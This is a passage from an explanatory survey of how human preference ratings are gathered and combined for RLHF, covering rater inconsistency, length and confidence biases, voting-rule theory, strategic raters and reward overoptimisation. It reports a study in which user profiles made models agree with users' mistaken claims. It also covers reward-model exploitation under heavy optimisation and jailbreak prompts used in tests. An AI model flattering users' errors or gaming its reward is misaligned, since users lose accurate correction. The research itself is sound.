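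The PRISM figure overstates the problem. Only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt, and different answers may deserve different scores. The strictest test, which also required the same model, left 44 cases. The researchers judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences and one to be a real but unsettled view. They attributed the other four to confusion or inattention. For example, one rater gave 47 to an answer that only repeated the prompt. Because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases, we can't tell from their counts what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

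PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

If inconsistent ratings are noise, a developer might want to discard the people who produce them. To study the effect, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated

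inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

They report that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean harm ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, however, the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

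To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Some of these prompts are probably close cases whose verdicts would change with any smaller pool. Repeating the exercise with random halves would show how many.

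The direction of the shift matters more than its size. Removing pure noise should barely change the average, but here the less consistent raters were also more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias the pooled result towards permissiveness. The filter may also be removing people whose views are more lenient.

The inconsistency ratio cannot settle this, because it does not compare two ratings of the same item. Someone who scores every privacy request at 80 gets a lower ratio than someone who distinguishes harmless privacy requests from dangerous ones, though the second person may be the more careful rater. *PluriHarms* describes disagreement about harm as systematic, which is another reason not to treat unusual raters as faulty. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter would probably not exclude a particular demographic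 group, but it could still exclude people who hold a particular opinion. Discarding ratings that a person contradicts on an identical item is easier to defend than discarding people whose scores vary within a topic. It is not yet known whether either kind of filtering produces better reward models.

### Choice blindness

People can also lose track of a choice they have just made. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapped them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure known as choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers.

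Fifty people recruited through Prolific each chose one answer from each of 20 pairs in Anthropic's public dataset. After half of these choices, participants were asked to explain their selection on a new page, which showed only the answer they had supposedly selected, with no A or B label. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

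In 21% of the swaps, the participant's explanation drew on the answer they had rejected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" for its statement about brightness. In another 34.5%, people raised no objection but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to trace to either answer.

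The experiment casts doubt on raters' explanations, which some datasets include as evidence of why people chose as they did. It does not show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came after participants had chosen. Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference, since many of the explanations still described the original choice.

Wu then tested the effect of wrong labels, whatever their cause. He trained two small reward models on 160,800 comparisons after reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The reward margin (the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers) halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% wrong labels and 4.5 points at 30%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy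 would hardly notice the problem.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains the difference. If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, A wins 73% of comparisons. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowers A's recorded win rate to 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 64%, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.57. A still ranks first, so accuracy can stay high while the margin shrinks.

Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. That is a concern because people are also least consistent when they see little difference between two answers. As the labels got worse, the reward model relied more on answer length, and the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. When half the labels were reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked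 no better than picking at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from.

### Length, confidence and formatting

Raters can see an answer's length, tone and layout at a glance, while checking its facts takes work. Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors, and missed more in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Scores for overall quality also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more confident.

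A more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), tested the reverse. When experimenters who knew which of an AI partner's statements were wrong added expressions of doubt to those statements, people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. When the doubts were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 were attached to correct statements, and the drop in acceptance of wrong ones was no longer statistically significant.

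To measure the effect of length, researchers often add it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · [length(A) − length(B)])

Here r is the overall strength of the model that wrote each answer, and the length difference is on a standardised scale. A positive γ means that longer answers win more often than the models' strength predicts. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a γ of 0.334 across about 12,000 votes on AI systems that search the web. For simple factual questions it was 0.156. Citations showed a similar pattern. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim beside them and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, and longer answers may also contain more useful information.

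Length matters less to some raters. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, γ was 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those votes and found no significant effect of length after allowing for how much distinct content each answer had. The voters slightly preferred answers with fewer citations from a wider range of sources. By contrast, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. One fixed penalty for length would therefore overcorrect some ratings, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content.

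There is less evidence on formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges did so 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs, too few to show that people prefer formatting.

### The question, the time and the rater's role

The form of the question can change experts' verdicts. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys scored some documents against a detailed rubric and compared others in pairs. The pairwise choices took less than half as long as the rubric scores and matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the scores. The intended order came from the model's instructions, so the study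 is better evidence that the format matters than that pairwise choices are right.

Instructions can also mean different things to different raters. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could rate consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. Clearer instructions only partly help. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, but the workers still reported more factual errors in off-topic answers, apparently because a bad overall impression affected their judgement of the facts.

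Ghafouri and colleagues argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements, although they did not test this. Hosking's data support the idea indirectly. Agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A tight time limit would leave raters little chance to check facts. Voters on public sites have no such limit, but *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, warns that some may not read both answers before voting.

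A rating also depends on the rater's role. Search Arena's voters judged responses to prompts they had written themselves. When three experts judged 100 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% by chance. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement because only the user knows the intention behind a prompt. A contractor who tries to judge as the company would is applying yet another standard.

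### When errors average out

A common reply to all this is that mistakes average out over many ratings. To see when that is true, write rater i's score for an answer as

scoreᵢ = q + b + eᵢ

where q is the answer's quality, b is an error that all raters share and eᵢ is rater i's own error. If the individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of s, their average over n raters has a standard deviation of s/√n. With s = 20 points, that is 10 points for four raters and 1 point for 400. The shared error does not shrink. If a confident tone adds 5 points to everyone's score, it adds 5 points to the average of any number of raters.

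The same is true of comparisons. If each rater independently makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, a majority of five raters is wrong about 6% of the time and a majority of 15 about 0.4%. But if a confident tone leads 60% of raters to prefer the worse answer, collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more likely and the developer more certain of it. A majority of five is then wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98%.

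In PluriHarms, 22% of raters scored two wordings of a request about reverse-engineering software more than 30 points apart, but some scores rose and others fell, and the average changed by only 1 point. For the two reactor requests, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the average fell by 15 points. Individual raters were about equally inconsistent in both cases, but a larger pool of raters would have averaged out the inconsistency only for the software requests.

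Repeating questions can reveal independent errors, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repetition would not reveal a shared error, because a rater who trusts a confident answer today will probably trust it again next week, and so will the other raters. Hosking and colleagues could measure the effect of confidence only because they had checked the facts themselves.

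## Merging raters who disagree or misreport

Averaging over many raters removes their independent mistakes, but it also averages over real differences of opinion, where there is no true score.

Pairwise comparisons record which answer each rater prefers but not by how much, so the reward learned from them can favour the answer with the lower average value. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But A's average value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, while B's is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. If the model switched from A to B, the majority would each lose 0.1 and the rest would each gain 1.

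Optimisation makes this worse. A base policy that gives each answer half the time has an average value of 0.77. At an optimisation pressure of β = 1, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time and the average falls to 0.74. At β = 10, it gives A 98% of the time and the average falls to 0.61. Even though every rater was honest and consistent, training on their ratings produced a policy that served them worse on average than the base policy.

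More data of the same kind would not help. If the majority valued B at 0 instead of 0.9, A would be the better answer, with an average of 0.60 against 0.40, but the recorded choices would be the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved more generally that when raters always pick their favourite and the data do not show who they are, no method can always recover the order of average values, even from unlimited comparisons.

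### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they followed. Their example is an AI assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly, but some low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

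With hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. The two rankings match because fitting stops when the predicted wins of each answer a equal its recorded wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), summing over every other answer b

The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with more wins must have a higher reward. The result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

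An answer's Borda count can also be calculated as the average, across raters, of the share of answers each rater likes less. A rater's top answer counts the same whether they urgently need it or only mildly prefer it to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average value when disagreement follows the same random pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant case breaks that condition because a few people care far more about one answer than anyone cares about the others.

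Under Borda count, whether A or B gets the higher reward can depend on the other answers in the dataset. Suppose we add an answer C to the first example, and the majority ranks them A, B, C while the minority ranks them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B now gets the higher reward, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B, and none ranks C first.

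Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. His theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and if its order for two options depends only on how people rank those two, then it must simply copy one person's ranking. Borda count escapes by giving up the condition about two options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much then depends on the choice of rule. They take 23 voters with these rankings, relabelled here:

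| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Borda count, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, puts Z first with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Most voters prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which forms a cycle. A rule called ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these majorities, X over Y, and puts Y first.

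*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that in a cycle like this, the fitted reward also depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If nobody had compared X with Z, a reward model would learn that X beats Y and Y beats Z, and it would rank X first, even though 15 of the 23 voters prefer Z to X.

### Two tests that reward models fail

Economists often judge voting rules by axioms, meaning conditions that any reasonable rule should satisfy. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another whenever every rater prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists.

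The reward model fails the majority test in the example with A, B and C. Most raters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the model ranks B first. This is arguably the better result, because B has a higher average value than A, and a developer who insists on majority consistency has to accept the lower average.

Failing the Pareto test is harder to defend. A reward model that can give any answer any score passes it. Ge and colleagues proved that a model can fail when its reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, which is what the final layer of a typical reward model calculates. Because the same weights have to fit every comparison, training can misrank a pair on which everyone agrees if that improves the fit on pairs where people are divided. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry penalty and a broad class of similar ones, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens, and it treats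 the features as fixed, whereas real training usually adjusts them too.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that passes both tests. It favours answers that win the most head-to-head majorities while respecting every unanimous preference. Because it follows majorities, it would put A first.

### How much value a rule can lose

Real raters waver, and their wavering contains information about how strongly they feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

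P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(λ · [u(A) − u(B)])

Here u is the value, between 0 and 1, that the rater places on an answer, and λ measures how sharply choices follow those values. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which here stands for optimisation pressure.) At λ = 5, the majority in the first example would choose A only 62% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it, while the minority would choose it less than 1% of the time. A's overall win rate would drop to 38%, and B would correctly get the higher reward. A regains its lead only when λ exceeds about 16, at which point the majority choose A almost as reliably as the minority choose B.

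Wavering does not always rescue the result. To measure what can still go wrong, Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers, in the worst case. They prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(λ) = (λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This is 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.5 at λ = 5 and 5.0 at λ = 10. In a population like the one used in the proof, with λ = 5, 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The small group almost always picks the special answer and the large group picks it less than half the time, so every comparison comes out 50–50. The special answer has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but it can't be identified from the data.

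Nash learning from human feedback, a 2024 alternative to fitting a reward model, achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL penalty, its distortion can reach about λ when λ is large, which is twice that of Nash learning, but it never exceeds D(λ)².

When training must keep the policy close to the base policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ. Suppose almost all comparisons involve a popular answer that the base policy hardly ever gives, so the rewards of two other answers depend mainly on how often each beats it. Most people like the first slightly and the second not at all, but a tiny minority loves the second. That minority wins the second answer a few extra comparisons, which give it a higher reward than the first. Because the KL penalty keeps the policy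 away from the popular answer, training pushes it towards the second answer, even though most people prefer the first.

This case depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy gives. Some mismatch is common, since developers sometimes train on pairs written by other companies' models. It is not yet known how badly RLHF can do without a large mismatch. All these bounds describe the worst possible population, and typical losses may be much smaller. The bounds also apply to leaderboards such as Arena that fit one Bradley-Terry score per model, so the top-ranked model may not have the highest average value to users.

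### Raising the worst-off group

One response to disagreement among raters is to stop averaging their ratings. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the smaller and more distinctive a group of raters is, the worse a single reward model fits it. In one of their tests, a majority of simulated raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on the pooled ratings wrote very positive text and ignored length.

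Their method sorts raters into groups by alternating between two steps. It assigns raters to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, then retrains each group's reward model on its members. The policy then maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual KL penalty:

maximise min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first example, if we ignore the penalty and assume that the rewards equal the true values, the best policy would give A about 9% of the time. Each group would then get an average value of 0.91, slightly below the 0.94 from always giving B but far above the 0.60 from always giving A.

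The rule ignores how many people are in each group, so it can greatly lower the average value people get. Suppose 99% of people value A at 1 and B at 0.2, and 1% value A at 0 and B at 0.3. The same calculation again gives A only 9% of the time, and everyone gets about 0.27 on average. Always giving A would average 0.99 across the population.

It also requires comparing rewards between groups, but preference comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards within each group. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, and that choice helps determine which group the policy protects. *MPO* (2025) says that the method takes a lot of computation, because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

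### Predicting a distribution of ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model but have it predict a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance that raters prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s marks an answer on which hidden context matters. One pair is not enough to estimate it, since a 60% win rate fits a small gap with a small spread as well as a large gap with a large spread. The model has to learn the difference from patterns across many answers.

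A test of this method used Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model was not told which of the two each rater had judged. The responses being rated explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. The drop correctly indicates that the combined data mix different standards.

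The researchers then used the predicted range to make scoring more cautious. They collected pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred it 25% of the time. The rate fell to 13% for a version that predicted a full distribution and scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. This version was 66% accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, and the standard model was 68% accurate.

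The experiment tested reward models and did not train an assistant on the cautious scores. Caution may also have a drawback outside safety, because giving any divisive answer a low score favours bland ones, even where a large group has good reason to want something else. The predicted range shows that people disagree, but not who they are or whether the disagreement is a reason to avoid the answer.

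### Different answers for different people

All the methods so far train one policy for everybody. If the model could recognise the two groups in the first example, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, and everyone would get a value of 1.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that works when groups overlap, as age and gender groups do. It keeps a separate policy for each group, blends the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after each comparison. With enough data, every group gets the best possible distortion guarantee, D(λ), measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

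They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups that together included everyone, and simulated one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the new algorithm, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a policy that picked coffees at random. Training one policy for everybody raised average value but left several groups worse off than random choice would have. In a second study, an AI model played different people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The figures were 1.07 for the new algorithm and 1.36 for Nash learning.

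Taste in coffee is a favourable case, because one person's choice of coffee doesn't harm anyone else. The approach also requires collecting personal information to identify each user's groups, both in training and after release. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of raters, so covering a group that makes up 1% of the population as accurately as the whole takes about 100 times as many raters. If members of a group disagree as much as the general public does, knowing a user's group doesn't help. This is a serious limitation, because age and country only weakly predicted people's choices in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

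An assistant can also adapt to each person by reading a profile or their earlier conversations. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models too agreeable. They generated 3,298 messages for 953 invented people. Each message contained a claim and invited agreement, and the researchers had recorded beforehand whether the claim deserved it. They counted a response as inappropriate agreement if it did not challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification. An AI grader made that judgement and matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

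Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests that the increase came from information about the user, not just from having a profile there.

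The effect was weaker when the profile was further from the message. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics conversation between them, the rate was 2.42 points higher than for a model with no added context. Without the profile, the same conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points. Conversations reflecting someone's personality raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when they came from a different person.

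The study added context to finished models, so it does not show what happens when developers train a model on one person's ratings. The people were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, so the figures are weak evidence of rates in ordinary use. Personalisation resolves a real disagreement between raters when it adapts to a person's taste in tone or detail, but the figures do show that adapting to their beliefs can leave their mistakes uncorrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out of tasks that call for factual correction.

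### Raters who misreport

So far, everyone has reported what they really think, but a rater who cares how the model turns out may do better by lying. In the example with A, B and C, B wins under Borda count with 70% against A's 60%. The majority, who prefer A, could still rank A first but claim to like C better than B. If slightly more than a third of them did so, B's score would fall below 60% and A would win.

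*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their ratings. Contractors may have little reason to care about the result, but voters on a public site or users with a political cause may have more. The theoretical work shows what raters could gain by misreporting but doesn't measure how many try it. Some people may also deliberately corrupt training feedback to damage a model, and researchers are developing training methods that tolerate a limited share of bad ratings.

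The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers rules that choose one winner from people's rankings when at least three options can win. Every such rule either always picks the same person's favourite (a dictatorship) or sometimes lets somebody get a better result by misreporting their ranking. A rule that nobody can manipulate in this way is called strategyproof. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never help you.

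Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example with two raters and two answers, D and E, to show that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated. The first rater values D at 0.5 and E at 0.75. The second values D at 0.5 and E at 0.375. If both report honestly, the worse-off rater gets 0.5 from D and 0.375 from E, so the method chooses D.

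Because the method protects whoever seems worst off, a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the first rater falsely reports a value of 0 for D. D then appears to leave that rater with nothing, so the method switches to E. The first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, while the honest rater drops to 0.375. If the policy can mix the two answers, it gives E about 57% of the time, and the first rater still gains.

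Methods that maximise the average are no safer. In another of the paper's examples, one rater falsely claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. This makes the policy almost worthless to everyone else, however many raters there are.

### The median and its price

Combining ratings by their median limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose five raters say how formal an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Both the mean and the median are 50. If the last rater reports 100 instead of 60, the mean rises to 58, close to the 60 that rater wanted, but the median stays at 50. The rater could move the median only by reporting a number below 50, which would pull the result further from their own view.

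Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this with an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It treats each rater's reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features and estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

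The result is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change a median's sign and create small opportunities to gain by lying. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain is roughly proportional to √(d/n) if each rater's comparisons cover the whole range of possible policies. The comparisons must cover bad policies as well as good ones because a lie could lead to a bad one.

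The algorithm avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature independently, but in real answers, features such as length and detail tend to vary together. Without the independence assumption, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best average value for k raters. For example, suppose ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1, share a second choice worth 0.99, and value everything else at almost nothing. The shared choice averages 0.99, while a dictatorship, which picks one rater's favourite, averages about 0.1, even if the dictator is chosen at random.

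The median has drawbacks even when the assumption holds. The bound on lost value for honest raters has two parts, which grow roughly as √(d/k) and k√(d/n). More raters reduce the first part but increase the second, so keeping the second constant with ten times as many raters requires 100 times as many comparisons from each. The developer must also record who made each comparison. The paper offers proofs but no tests on a language model.

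A more serious problem is that using the median discounts sincere strong feeling along with exaggeration. In the first example, the difference in value between A and B is +0.1 for 60% of people and −1 for the other 40%. The mean is −0.34, which favours B, but the median is +0.1, which favours A. The convergence guarantee requires the median and the mean to approach each other as more raters join, which they would do in a symmetrical population but not in this one.

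Voting separately on each question has the same weakness. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers models that choose between two options in each situation. Its voting rule counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. The rule is strategyproof because every vote has two options and a person's total value is the sum over all the situations. The paper also studies random dictatorship, which follows one person chosen at random. In the first example, random dictatorship would give A 60% of the time, as RLHF does at β = 1, and the average value would be 0.74.

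Developers can also try paying raters in ways that encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes designed to do this even when nobody knows the right answer. One of them, Bayesian truth serum, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Payments could work for contractors, who already rate for money, but would be harder to introduce for users and public voters, who rate for free.

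## How optimisation magnifies small biases in ratings

Even if raters are honest and a developer merges their ratings sensibly, the reward model will overrate some answers and underrate others. Small errors matter little when the reward model ranks two ordinary answers, but they matter more in training because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, which are especially likely to be overrated. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

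### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring this effect with human raters would be expensive, since each point on a curve would need many new ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

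At first, both scores rose. With more optimisation the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

In these formulas, a describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and b how quickly the improvement runs out. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and fall to zero at d = 5. KL divergence is d², so the gain disappears at four times the divergence that produced the best result. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it disappears at about 7.4 times that divergence.

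The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. The researchers chose their best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

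The results from Gao and colleagues also make KL divergence harder to use as a safety limit. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method does not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty to the reward worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

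Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because error accounts for the other point. True quality still rises with the score on average, but half as fast.

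Fresh ratings should reduce this second problem. If a developer splits the same total movement d into k rounds and retrains the reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it, and it assumes a and b stay constant across rounds.

The gold model is right by definition, so these experiments capture only the errors a reward model makes when learning from ratings. They leave out errors in the ratings themselves, such as a shared preference for confident mistakes. With real raters, answer quality could start to fall while their approval is still rising.

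### How much optimisation the ratings can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

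Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat training as a selection problem in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that, with a KL divergence of at most K and M comparisons, the gain in quality cannot exceed

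σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The first half of the formula reflects the fact that a policy with divergence K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K random answers. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, which accounts for the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues had measured. The second half reflects the limited data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit on performance and mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

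Extra ratings therefore bring slowly diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%.

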